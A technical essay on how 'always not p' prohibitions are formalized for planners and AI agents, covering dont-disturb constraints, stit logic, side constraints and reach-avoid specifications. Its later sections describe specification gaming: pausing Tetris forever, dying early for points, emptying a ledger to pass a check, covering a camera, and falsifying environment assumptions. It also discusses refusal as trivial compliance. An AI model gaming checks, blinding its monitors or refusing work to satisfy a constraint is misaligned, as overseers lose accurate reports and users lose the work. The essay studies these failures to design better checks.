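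Wang's lecture notes *NARS as an AGI* explain that a decision rule considers an event's desire-value, along with other factors, before turning the event into a goal that the system pursues. The drawback of this flexibility is that the system has to make a yes-or-no decision from graded evidence, and the weak reason to press that remains under an anti-goal may be enough to make it press. A planner with an accurate model and □¬hurt as a constraint has no such reason.

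The two approaches complement each other. □¬p is a precise test that anyone can apply to a trajectory, whatever produced it, while Xu's rules let an agent choose when it knows too little to calculate which trajectories are likely.

### Verdicts

The three middle columns assume an agent that has an accurate model and compares whole courses of action. "Allowed" means the form neither rules out the behavior nor gives the agent a reason for it.

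| Case | ¬p at the end | ◇¬p | □¬p | What removes the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | ruled out only at the last step, unless hurt is permanent | allowed | ruled out | comparison with not pressing, or use as a constraint; over several steps, □¬p as well |
| Needless act | allowed | allowed | allowed | a cost for each action, or inaction as the default |
| Passing violation | allowed | allowed | ruled out | □¬p |
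| Dropped goal | p allowed on the way but not at the end | goal complete at the start, so p allowed later | ruled out | □¬p, if the agent keeps it until the run ends |
| Manufactured removal | allowed | allowed | ruled out | no reward for removals, or □¬p as a hard constraint |

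## Not causing p and ensuring that p never happens

The formula □¬p concerns states of the world, which don't record who caused them. Suppose the customer has sown new grass, and let p now be "the new grass is flattened". A trajectory violates □¬p if the robot drives over the grass, but also if the neighbor's child runs across it while the robot is unloading at the door. To satisfy □¬p, the robot must therefore keep the child off too, perhaps by shutting the gate or standing in the way, even if the customer only wanted the robot to be careful.

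If the robot can't stop the child, every trajectory contains p. With □¬p as a hard constraint, no plan is valid, so the robot has to refuse even a delivery along the street that would do no damage. Changing p back to "the robot is on the grass" only partly helps, because the child could pick the robot up and put it there.

This problem doesn't arise in classical planning, where only the agent's actions change the state.

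### Dont-disturb and restore

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics prohibits a robot from injuring a human being and also from allowing harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, turned the first half into constraints for a planner. In their main example, a user tells a "softbot" (a software robot) to reduce disk utilization below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has copied to tape. A utility function could rule this out, but the planner might then have to examine every plan to find the best one, so Weld and Etzioni wanted a method that needed less computation.

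Their constraint dont-disturb(C) protects a condition C. Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j and every way θ of replacing the variables in C with objects,

if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wⱼ.

In LTL this is Cθ → □Cθ for each instance of C. To protect files that have no backup, the user writes

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

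which means that anything on tape or on disk at the start must stay on at least one of them.

Substituting ¬p for C gives the constraint ¬p → □¬p. This is equivalent to □¬p if p is false at the start, but it requires nothing if p is already true. In Weld and Etzioni's example, an agent has to keep a user's files protected from reading. If a file is already readable, the agent may leave it that way, but it must not make any others readable. Likewise, a robot that the wind has pushed onto the lawn may drive off, which a hard □¬p would not allow, but it may also stay on the grass all day.

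A second constraint, restore(C), is for things that an agent may disturb temporarily, such as drawers it opens or files it uncompresses. It compares only the first and last states. If Cθ is true in W₀, it must be true at the end, unless the user's goal implies that it is false. An agent under restore may therefore violate the condition along the way, which is acceptable for a drawer but not for the only copy of a file.

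Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the user's goal and the user's goal above restore. The softbot should therefore refuse to free disk space if the only way to free enough is to delete files that have no backups, but it should carry out a command even if the only way to do so leaves a file uncompressed.

The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds cleanup actions and gives up on any cleanup it can't achieve. It can therefore choose an action that makes a mess nothing can clean up, even when another action would have achieved the goal without that mess. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, which they attribute partly to most actions being reversible.

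Both constraints are relative to the state in which the user gives a command. If Monday's command leaves a file uncompressed, the agent does not have to compress it again after Tuesday's command.

### The four repairs

Before adding an action to the plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint. It computes the condition under which the effect would make the constraint false. For the effect ¬P and the constraint dont-disturb(P ∨ Q), the condition is ¬Q, because removing P does no harm while Q is true. For the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a file, the condition is that the file is not on tape. If the planner finds such a threat, it has four possible repairs:

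| Repair | What the planner does | For `rm paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | adds the action anyway, if the effect was already true in the initial state | unavailable, because the file existed at the start |
| Confront | if the effect occurs only under some condition, makes that condition false before acting | unavailable, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally |
| Evade | makes sure that the harmful condition is false after the action, using regression to find what must be true beforehand | copies the file to tape first |
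| Refuse | rejects the action and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal | looks for another way to free space |

Evasion adds a backup only when a candidate plan includes a deletion. A softbot with the goal "no file is lost", by contrast, might copy files that nobody was going to delete.

The disavow rule, as Weld and Etzioni state it, has a gap because it tests a single effect instead of the whole constraint. Suppose a file exists only on tape, and the user wants the tape blank and the disk less than 90% full. The planner can evade the threat from erasing the tape by copying the file to disk first. If the disk is then too full, the planner can delete the new copy. The disavow rule allows this deletion because the file wasn't on the disk at the start. Every action passes its test, but the file is gone and the plan violates dont-disturb. The planner could close the gap by disavowing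 an effect only if the whole instance Cθ was false at the start.

### Why dont-disturb constraints never conflict

The empty plan satisfies any set of dont-disturb constraints, since every instance that was true at the start stays true if nothing changes. Together, dont-disturb(q) and dont-disturb(¬q) only prohibit changing q, but no trajectory satisfies both □q and □¬q. Weld and Etzioni point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of ordinary behavioral constraints is consistent, whereas a user of dont-disturb never needs to check.

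The guarantee covers only the constraints, and satisfying them may make the user's goal unachievable. It also holds only if nobody else changes the world. If a child can run onto the grass, the empty plan no longer ensures that the grass stays intact.

Weld and Etzioni's formal definition also differs from their informal one once other people can act. The informal definition requires that none of the agent's actions make C false. The formal definition counts damage by the child as a violation too, because it concerns the states after each action, whatever caused them. The planner's test follows the informal definition, because it checks only the effects of the agent's own actions.

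Someone still has to list the conditions that the agent must not disturb. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) discusses planners that look for side effects nobody listed. It defines a side effect as any change that a plan causes and the goal did not prescribe. In the paper's example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. One method minimizes the number of propositions the plan changes, and another minimizes the number of other agents' goals it makes unreachable. Both concern the effects of the truck's own plan, so neither requires the truck to clear obstacles it didn't create.

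### Vigilance

Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it prevents a human from harming herself. A computer that asks whether the user really wants to delete all their files is a primitive example. To specify how vigilant an agent should be, they suggest adding an argument to dont-disturb and restore that names whose behavior the constraint covers:

| Argument | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
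| self | avoid violations of its own, and clean up after itself |
| Sam | try to prevent violations by Sam, and clean up after Sam |
| everyone | try to prevent all violations, and clean up after all other agents |

Weld and Etzioni doubted that vigilance would work well. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so its tidying might undo their work or start before they have finished. They also expected users to find a vigilant agent extremely annoying. Their most serious objection was that an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could perhaps prevent.

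Vigilance also removes the guarantee against conflicts. If Sam is about to delete one file and a colleague is about to delete another, the agent may be able to stop only one of them, and doing nothing would protect neither file. Weld and Etzioni require only an attempt at prevention, which avoids the contradiction but leaves open how much effort is enough. A planner that must satisfy □¬p cannot stop at an attempt. Like an agent using Xu's "prevent" operation, it must act against p whatever the cause.

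### Constraints on actions

A designer can also make a prohibition cover only what the agent does by stating it in terms of actions. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022), in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, apply PDDL3's operators to the actions in a plan rather than the states it visits. A plan satisfies "always not a" if none of its steps is the action a. In one of their test problems, such constraints keep a second truck parked by prohibiting all its drive actions.

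To enforce such a ban, their method deletes the action from the problem before planning starts. Their aim was to help planners, and a standard planner did solve more of the 160 problems with the whole set of action constraints (152) than without them (135).

Action constraints can distinguish plans that no state constraint can. Bonassi and colleagues give an example with two actions that have different preconditions but the same effect. Both preconditions are true at the start, so a plan passes through the same states whichever action it uses. For instance, a delivery record might contain only "signed", whether the customer signed for the parcel or the robot forged the signature. To rule out forgery, a designer would have to constrain the robot's actions, because the resulting state is the same in both cases.

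A ban on driving over the grass doesn't require the robot to stop the child. But it also allows the robot to flatten the grass in any way the designer forgot to ban. The robot could release a loaded cart at the top of the slope or ask a neighbor to walk across the grass. The designer could ban these actions too, but the list would have to include every action that might lead to p.

### The logic of "seeing to it that"

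A third approach is to put the agent into the formula. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, use stit logic, named after "sees to it that", in which [a stit: Q] means that agent a sees to it that Q. Time branches toward the future, and Q is settled at a moment if it is true there however things continue. The formula [a stit: Q] is true at a moment m if a made an earlier choice such that:

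- Q is settled true at every moment simultaneous with m that the choice left possible.
- Q is not settled true at some other simultaneous moment that was possible before the choice.

So a's choice guaranteed Q, and Q was not inevitable. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9* explains, for a related operator, that without the second condition the agent would get credit for what the circumstances already made necessary.

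Combining stit with "always" gives two formulas to compare with □¬p, where r is the robot:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [r stit: □¬p] | the robot sees to it that p never happens |
| □¬p | p never happens |
| □¬[r stit: p] | the robot never sees to it that p |

Each formula implies the one below it, because an agent can see to something only if it is true. The top formula is very demanding because it is false whenever the robot's choices leave anyone else free to cause p.

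Belnap and Perloff also distinguish prohibitions from duties to prevent. In one of their examples, from *The Three Musketeers*, d'Artagnan's father tells him never to sell an old yellow horse. They interpret this as an instruction to refrain, where refraining from Q is [a stit: ¬[a stit: Q]]. They conjecture that a prohibition on seeing to it that Q is equivalent to an obligation to refrain from seeing to it that Q. The prohibition is not in general equivalent to an obligation to see to it that Q is false. On this reading, d'Artagnan must not sell the horse, but his father's words don't oblige him to stop a thief from selling it.

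### Getting someone else to do it

If the robot persuades a neighbor to walk over the grass, one might expect the right description to be "the robot sees to it that the neighbor sees to it that p". But in stit logic, this is impossible. The proof uses the assumption that any combination of simultaneous choices by different agents can occur:

- If the neighbor chooses after the robot, the neighbor could still decide not to walk, so the robot's choice has guaranteed nothing.
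- If they choose at the same moment, the robot's choice is compatible with every choice open to the neighbor, including staying off the grass.
- If the neighbor chose before the robot, the neighbor had already settled the matter and the robot's choice made no difference.

Belnap and Perloff offer other descriptions of what happens when one person gets another to act. Queen Anne orders d'Artagnan to retrieve her diamond tags, and so sees to it that he is obliged to retrieve them. Cardinal Richelieu sees to it that a prisoner either agrees to spy on his wife or goes back to his cell. Aramis sees to it that a piece of news will very probably reach Lord de Winter.

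Preventing someone from acting is different, because one agent can guarantee that another does not do something. In their example, a count makes sure that a woman misses a rendezvous by kidnapping her. A vigilant robot that blocks the neighbor's way similarly guarantees that p does not happen.

The table applies four versions of the prohibition to five cases. The column for dont-disturb uses the planner's test of the robot's own effects.

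| What happens | □¬p | Ban on driving over the grass | dont-disturb(¬p) | □¬[r stit: p] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives over the grass | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| The robot releases a cart that is certain to roll over the grass | violation | allowed | violation if the model lists the damage as an effect | violation |
| The robot asks a neighbor to walk across, and the neighbor does | violation | allowed | allowed | allowed |
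| A cart is already rolling toward the grass, and the robot could stop it but doesn't | violation | allowed | allowed | violation |
| A child decides to run across | violation | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Only □¬p counts the request to the neighbor as a violation, but it also makes the robot responsible for what the child does. The stit version, □¬[r stit: p], unexpectedly counts doing nothing about the rolling cart as a violation. Doing nothing is one of the robot's choices, and here it guarantees p when another choice would have prevented it. The formula therefore distinguishes guaranteeing p from leaving p open, rather than doing from allowing.

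A designer who wants to rule out the request could prohibit the robot from seeing to it that p is highly probable. This prohibition applies to the persuasive robot, but it may also apply to one that delivers a football to the child next door. The designer therefore has to decide what probability is too high and whether the robot's reasons matter.

Prohibiting joint action goes too far in the other direction. Belnap and Perloff say that a group strictly sees to something if its members' simultaneous choices guarantee it and no smaller group's choices do. Suppose the neighbor steps toward the grass at a moment when the robot could block the way. The neighbor's step alone doesn't guarantee p, because the robot might block it, and the robot's standing aside doesn't either, because the neighbor might stay back. Together the two choices guarantee p. If the robot must never be part of a group that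 strictly sees to it that p, it therefore has to block the neighbor, so the prohibition requires it to prevent p.

### Side constraints and the paradox of deontology

Suppose five children are about to run across the new grass, and the robot can stop them only by driving across a corner of it to shut the gate. If every crossing by anyone carries a penalty, the robot should drive across, since one crossing is better than five. If the hard constraint is □¬p, where p means that anyone, including the robot, is crossing the grass, no plan is valid, because a crossing happens either way. If the constraint covers only the robot's own crossings, the robot must stay off the grass and let the children cross.

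Philosophers have argued about the same choice in ethics. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contrasts a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize rights violations, with a theory that treats rights as "side constraints upon the actions to be done" (quoted in a University at Buffalo course module). A side constraint limits what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations by others.

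Scheffler (1985) defined an agent-centred restriction as one that it is sometimes wrong to violate even when a violation would minimize the total number of violations of the same restriction and have no other morally relevant consequences. He thought such restrictions seem paradoxical, because if violations are bad, it is hard to see why an agent should allow five violations rather than commit one. This problem is known as the paradox of deontology, after the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong whatever good they would do.

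A common reply is that the duty is relative to the agent. *Absolutism, Utilitarianism and Agent-Relative Constraints* describes the agent's thought as "I mustn't", which concerns the agent's own conduct rather than the total number of violations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), critics find this concern with one's own moral conduct narcissistic. The reply also has to cover an agent who could prevent five of their own later violations by committing one now. To forbid that one violation, the duty has to apply separately to each occasion as well as to each agent. A planner that minimizes the robot's own crossings over a whole trajectory would therefore not be following a side constraint, because it would accept one crossing today to avoid five tomorrow.

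Other replies focus on the victim. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, bases the constraint on the relation between the agent and the people the agent would wrong. Bruns (2021) defends constraints that are not relative to the agent by giving people's moral standing priority over what might happen to them. These replies may explain why it is wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings, but they don't help with the lawn, since grass has no moral standing. A designer needs a more practical reason for a constraint on property, such as being able to predict what the robot will do.

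One could also deny that wrongs to different people add up, so that five violations are no worse than one. But according to the encyclopedia, five deaths would then also be no worse than one, and there would be no reason to save the larger group.

Threshold deontologists hold that a constraint applies until the consequences of respecting it become bad enough. Torturing an innocent person, for example, might be wrong if it would save two lives but permissible if it would save a thousand. In planning terms, this replaces a hard constraint with a very large but finite penalty. Any particular threshold is difficult to justify, and the threshold can create a bad incentive. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it might seem permissible to endanger one more person so that killing an innocent person to save them all becomes permissible.

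Deontologists also disagree about helping others do wrong. On one view the encyclopedia describes, an agent who merely enables someone else's killing has not caused the death, so the absolute prohibition on killing doesn't cover driving terrorists to where they can kill a policeman, if they would otherwise kill the driver's family. Such limits make duties less likely to conflict but easier to evade, and the legal scholar Leo Katz calls this evasion "avoision". The designer of the delivery robot faces the same trade-off. A ban that covers only the robot's own driving never conflicts with another such ban, but it leaves the robot free to ask the neighbor.

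The hard constraints in Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its AI model Claude limit only Claude's own actions. Claude must never assist a bioweapons attack, but the constraints don't instruct it to prevent one. Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes give unattractive results for the sake of predictability, and notes that Claude can always comply with every hard constraint at once by refusing.

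## Unintended ways to satisfy "always not p"

A delivery robot told to keep off the lawn can satisfy □¬p by never leaving the depot. If the designer tests p by checking the robot's own map, the robot can also pass the test by redrawing the lawn's boundary on that map. The five earlier test cases mostly arose from formalizing "avoid p" incorrectly, but these two failures remain even when the designer writes □¬p correctly.

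### Doing nothing

RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* point out that doing nothing easily satisfies a safety property. If only the agent's own actions can bring about p, the empty plan always satisfies □¬p.

In 2013, Tom Murphy wrote a program to play Nintendo games. It looked for values in the console's memory that rose while Murphy played, then searched for button presses that made them rise again. In Tetris, it never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. Murphy hadn't given the program a rule against losing, but the paused game satisfies "the game is never lost" for as long as the console stays on.

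Pausing was more useful in another game, Bubble Bobble. The program paused for about a thousand frames until its search found a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. Pausing satisfies □¬p whether the program is waiting for a good opportunity or has given up.

The usual repair is to add a goal, as in ¬p U delivered. A robot that waits at the depot forever violates this formula because it never delivers. Control engineers call such requirements reach-avoid problems. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines them with a target set and a set of allowed states. The system must reach the target set and stay within the allowed states until then.

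The words "at all earlier times" restrict the robot only until it delivers the parcel, so it may then drive home across the lawn. *Fossil 2.0* (2023), which presents a tool for verifying and controlling dynamical systems, notes that under its "reach while avoid" property, a trajectory may leave the goal set and then enter the unsafe set. A stronger property, "reach-and-stay while avoid", requires the system to eventually enter a final set and stay there. For the delivery, □¬p ∧ ◇delivered also covers the trip home. But a robot that delivers one parcel and then stops forever satisfies this formula too, so an owner who wants regular deliveries has to specify them.

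For agents built on large language models, doing nothing often means refusing. *LCO* (2026) describes a judge that scores an agent's helpfulness from 1 to 10. It is told to penalize refusals that are too defensive or poorly justified, especially when the task is safe, and to lower the score severely for safety violations. The judge still has to decide which refusals are too defensive. If it is lenient about refusals, idle agents will score well, but if it is strict, agents will have a reason to take risks.

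*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, uses a measure called the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly with a plan that satisfies the safety property. A monitor that blocks every action therefore scores zero. In one of the reviewed studies, safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The agents had found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, but it illustrates how little we may learn about the whole task from the number of blocked actions.

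### Harm after the last state

Suppose a robot lights a fuse with its first action, the fuse burns for ten steps, and the robot's plan ends after four. Let p be "the shed has exploded". Since p is false in every state from s₀ to s₄, the trajectory satisfies □¬p, although the shed will explode in s₁₁. The plan is acceptable under both ways of interpreting LTL on finite trajectories. Under LTLf, the trajectory ends at s₄, and if the last state is repeated forever instead, the fuse always has seven steps left to burn.

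The decision that makes harm unavoidable can come well before the harm. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if the agent can prevent it by changing course just beforehand. Losing a point in the video game Pong often isn't locally avoidable, because the critical error comes hundreds of frames earlier.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a simulated walking robot must stay below a certain height. If a movement sends the robot too high, it can't prevent the violation once it is in the air. If the designer ended the run while the robot was still rising toward the limit, the trajectory would contain no violation.

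An agent that can end the run itself can also satisfy □¬p by stopping early. If every step carries a 1% chance of p, an agent that stops after one step satisfies the formula with probability 0.99, compared with 0.37 for one that continues for 100 steps.

Learning agents do find ways to score more by ending an attempt early. In Road Runner, an Atari game in which a coyote chases the player, agents learn to die at a precise moment on Level 1 so that they replay part of the level, which earns more points than playing Level 2. The extra points reinforce this behavior, not the avoidance of later violations. Saunders and colleagues had defined dying on Level 1 as the catastrophe to be avoided. They trained a classifier to imitate a human overseer and block fatal moves, which reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them.

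To stop an agent from quitting early, a designer can put the end of the run outside the agent's control, or count any run that ends before the task is done as a failure. To prevent harm that occurs after the plan ends, the designer can require the plan to end in a state from which p will never follow, which depends on a model of what happens after the plan. Alternatively, the designer can prohibit the causes of p as well as p itself, with a constraint such as "no fuse is ever burning", which depends on a list of those causes.

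Current language-model agents have the same weakness. Dantas and colleagues define a plan's safety on a finite trajectory and report that runtime monitoring of agents provides guarantees only for single steps or short horizons.

### Removing what p is about

The requirement "no patient is ever in pain" can be written □¬∃x (patient(x) ∧ pain(x)), where ∃x means "there is an x such that". This formula is true in an empty hospital, so a system that manages the hospital could satisfy it by treating pain, but also by discharging everyone who might need treatment and turning new patients away.

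Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found the same flaw in software they had written to check the work of AI agents. In one task, an agent has to repair a financial ledger that doesn't balance. The check tested whether debits equaled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both tests, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The agent's instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the check didn't test for deletions.

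The catalog contained 47 checks with this kind of flaw, all in code that had shipped and passed review. Bhardwaj and colleagues found them by running the checks on deliberately damaged work, so the count includes every flawed check that an agent could have exploited, whether or not any agent did.

A check can also miss the material it is meant to examine, even when nobody has deleted that material. Another check in the catalog looked for invented legal citations. It used a list of law reports to build its search pattern, then compared each citation it found with the same list. When a document cited an invented case in a series missing from the list, the search found no citations and the document passed. The check was therefore weakest on invented citations to unlisted series, which it most needed to catch.

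The usual fix is to test that the subject exists before testing anything else about it. The ledger check now lists the identifiers of the original transactions and fails if any is missing, so it also catches partial deletion. A hospital could likewise list its patients at the start and require that each stay in its care and free of pain.

But this rule would count a patient who recovers and goes home as a violation, and it would ignore anyone the hospital turned away. Checking names may not be enough either. In the Tmax incident described earlier, a model deleted its source documents and put placeholders under the old names, which would pass such a check.

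Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that good results on familiar tests can be misleading. Their repaired checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but the same checks wrongly accepted 23.3% when tested on a new family of changes.

### Changing the detector

A monitor learns about p only through a detector, such as a camera, a log or a piece of code. If p̂ stands for "the detector reports p", the monitor enforces □¬p̂ rather than □¬p. A robot that covers the camera before driving over the grass satisfies □¬p̂ but violates □¬p.

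Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check self-attested if the thing being checked controls the value that the check relies on. They write a check on a subject s as Q(f(s)), where f extracts a value from s and Q tests it. If s can set f(s) regardless of the facts, some s will pass without having the property being checked.

In one example, a rule required every "pass" verdict to include a reason. The program checked whether the reason was blank by calling the reason's own text-trimming function. A blank reason could be built with a version of that function that returned "looks-fine", and the verdict would pass. Checking that a reason existed would not have caught this either, because the blank reason was still an object.

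Another example was an installer test that used a stand-in for the real system. The stand-in always reported that the installation had succeeded, although many real systems would have refused it. No agent had tampered with anything, but the test had the same weakness as a check in which the thing being checked supplies the result.

The fix is to take the value from a source the subject can't control. For the blank reason, this means using the programming language's own trimming function. For the robot, it might mean using a camera on the customer's house.

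If the formula also includes "the camera is working", the monitor needs a trustworthy report of that too, so the protection has to come from limits on what the agent can change. Bhardwaj and colleagues require that an agent have no write access to the check on its work, but they acknowledge that if the same model wrote both the work and the check, the two may contain the same mistakes.

### Making an assumption false

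Designers often promise that p will never happen only if the surroundings behave as expected. For the delivery, the requirement might be

□open → □¬p,

or "if the street is always open, the robot never goes on the lawn". A robot can satisfy this by parking a trailer across the entrance to the street and then driving over the grass. Here p does happen, but the requirement as a whole is true because its assumption is false.

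This problem arises in reactive synthesis, in which a program constructs a controller from a logical specification. The specification usually has the form "assumptions → guarantees", and the controller must satisfy it whatever its environment does. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) compares such a controller to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

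Their formal example has an environment that makes requests, r, and a system that issues grants, g:

(□◇r ∧ □(r → ○(¬r W g))) → □(r → ○g).

The environment is supposed to make infinitely many requests (□◇r), but it may not repeat a request until it gets a grant. The system is supposed to grant each request in the next step. This guarantee is a case of "always not p", where p means that a request goes without a grant in the next step. The system can satisfy the whole formula by never granting anything. After the first request, the environment must then either stop making requests, which violates □◇r, or repeat the request without a grant, which violates the other assumption.

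The specification also no longer constrains the controller if an assumption fails by accident. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st arrives, the system may stop serving any of them.

A common fix comes from GR(1), a restricted class of specifications for which synthesis is much faster. Under the GR(1) interpretation, the system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. This rules out the system that never issues grants, because that system fails to answer a request while the environment's safety assumption still holds.

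The repair doesn't work if the guarantee is only that each request eventually gets a grant, □(r → ◇g). A system that never issues grants does not violate this guarantee at any particular moment, so it can still force the environment to violate an assumption first. The repair also doesn't prevent the trailer trick, because the robot closes the street before it touches the lawn.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show a synthesis tool producing such a strategy. A robot and a moving obstacle share a small maze. The robot must keep visiting two corners, and the specification assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. The natural solution is for each to let the other pass, but the tool's strategy lets the obstacle move up and then parks the robot in one of the obstacle's corners forever. The robot never completes its own rounds,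 but the strategy still satisfies the specification because it makes the assumption false.

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement, called non-conflictingness, that the environment must always have some way left to satisfy its liveness assumptions. Their algorithm finds the solution in which both sides keep moving, and its worst-case running time grows at the same rate as the standard method's.

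No LTL formula can express this requirement, because it depends on which options remain open as well as on what happens. The same trajectory may be acceptable in a system that always leaves the obstacle a way through but not in one where no other trajectory is possible.

Non-conflictingness protects only liveness assumptions, so it doesn't help with the trailer, where □open is a safety assumption. Designers can look for such problems in advance by computing the positions from which a system can falsify its safety assumptions, as *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes. Here, those positions would include the entrance to the street.

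*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) goes further and accepts an assumption only if some environment can keep it true, so that the system cannot trivially falsify it. Bloem and colleagues consider a similar condition rather strong. Such a condition would exclude □open, even though the street normally stays open when nobody blocks it.

An assumption can also be wrong without any interference from the system. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), the designers assumed that the distance sensor would read "clear" after the forklift turned. When the forklift turned in the corner of a real room, it faced another wall and stopped.

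### Vacuity checking

Some of these problems can be detected before anyone uses the system. Model checking automatically tests whether every trajectory of a system satisfies a formula. *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* uses the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is vacuously true in a system where nobody sends a request. A successful check is then no evidence of how the system handles requests.

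*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives a definition from earlier work by Beer and colleagues. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if one part of the formula could be replaced by anything else and the formula would still be true. In practice, a program can try the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy:

1. Start with a formula that the system satisfies, such as □(request → ◇grant).
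2. Replace ◇grant with "false". The result is equivalent to □¬request.
3. Check the new formula. If the system satisfies it, no request ever occurs and the original result was vacuous.
4. If the system violates it, the checker can produce a trajectory that contains a request. Since the system satisfies the original formula, that request eventually gets a grant.

*LASA* (2025) applies vacuity checking to computer-chip security properties written with a language model's help. According to the paper, vacuity checking takes roughly the computation of an ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula.

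Vacuity checking detects the system that never issues grants. Replacing the guarantee in the specification with "false" leaves the claim that the assumptions fail on every trajectory, which is true of that system. Vacuity checking also detects a hospital that never has patients. But if the hospital starts with patients and the system then removes them, the claim "there are never any patients" is false, so the checker reports no problem.

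Vacuity checking detects nothing for a plain □¬p. Replacing p with "true" gives a formula that no trajectory satisfies, so the result never counts as vacuous, even for a robot that sits in the depot forever. Vacuity checking also can't detect an explosion after the last state or a camera that the robot has covered.

### Is the fault in the choice of p?

In the hospital case, the problem is that the designer chose the wrong p, not that theAI's constraint has the form "always not p". This explanation works less well for the other cases.

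| Failure | Would a better p remove it? |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Only if the task has a deadline. The designer can then include "the deadline has passed without a delivery" in p. |
| Harm after the last state | Only for causes the designer thinks of, such as a burning fuse. |
| Removing what p is about | Yes. The designer can include the loss or neglect of patients in p. |
| Changing the detector | No. The designer chose the right p, but the monitor receives a false report of it. |
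| Making an assumption false | No. The trouble comes from making the prohibition conditional. |

If a task has no deadline, no choice of p makes □¬p require the agent to finish it, because ◇delivered is not a safety property on infinite trajectories. The designer has to add a second formula to require completion.

In the fuse example, the original p was also correct. □¬p would reject the plan if the trajectory were long enough to include the explosion, so the problem is that the trajectory ends too early. Prohibiting burning fuses removes one cause of explosions, but the robot could still leave a gas tap open.

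The covered camera example supports half of the reply. The robot's actual trajectory violates □¬p, so the temporal form didn't cause the failure, but the choice of p didn't cause it either.

The reply is weakest when the specification includes an assumption about the environment. A designer could drop the assumption and require □¬p unconditionally, but then there may be no controller that satisfies the specification. If the designer keeps a liveness assumption, the controller must also leave the environment able to fulfill it, and no formula about single trajectories can express that requirement.

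## What trajectory constraints cost a planner

If only the agent's actions change the world and every action has a known result, □¬p is one of the easiest requirements for a planner to handle, because checking it takes no memory of earlier states. Some other temporal requirements do need that memory, and in the worst case even a short LTL formula needs an extremely large automaton. □¬p can still make a plan harder to find, because it may rule out the plans that are easy to find.

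### A single "always not p"

A finite automaton reads a sequence one item at a time and moves between a fixed set of its own states. An automaton for □¬p needs only two states, "ok" and "violated". It starts in "ok", moves to "violated" when it reads a state of the world where p is true, and stays there.

A planner doesn't even need to store which of the two states the automaton is in. Like TLPlan, it can discard a partial plan as soon as the automaton reaches "violated", so the automaton is in "ok" for every plan it keeps. The planner is then searching the original problem with the states where p holds removed. With n propositions there are still at most 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions with or without the constraint.

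A planner can handle a trajectory constraint directly if its programmers have built in a test for it. Most classical planners accept only end-state goals, so researchers often "compile away" the constraint by translating the problem into an ordinary one that has a solution exactly when the original does. Any classical planner that supports the necessary features can then solve the translated problem.

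### Regression

An action's precondition concerns the state before the action, but □¬p also concerns the state after it. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, TCORE, that handles this with regression, which turns a condition on the next state into an equivalent condition on the present one.

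Many actions have conditional effects, which occur only if some condition is true when the agent acts. For a proposition f and an action a, let Γ_f(a) be the condition under which a makes f true, and Γ_¬f(a) the condition under which a makes f false. The regression of f through a is then

R(f, a) = Γ_f(a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(a)).

So f will be true after the action if the action makes it true, or if it is true already and the action doesn't make it false. TCORE regresses a longer formula by replacing each proposition in it with the corresponding condition.

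Suppose the robot is now delivering a drum of paint. Driving spills the paint if the drum is cracked, and the customer requires □¬spilled. For the action "drive", TCORE proceeds as follows:

1. Driving makes "spilled" true if the drum is cracked, so Γ_spilled(drive) = cracked.
2. Driving never cleans up a spill, so Γ_¬spilled(drive) = false.
3. Therefore R(spilled, drive) = cracked ∨ (spilled ∧ ¬false) = cracked ∨ spilled. This is the condition under which there will be spilled paint after the drive.
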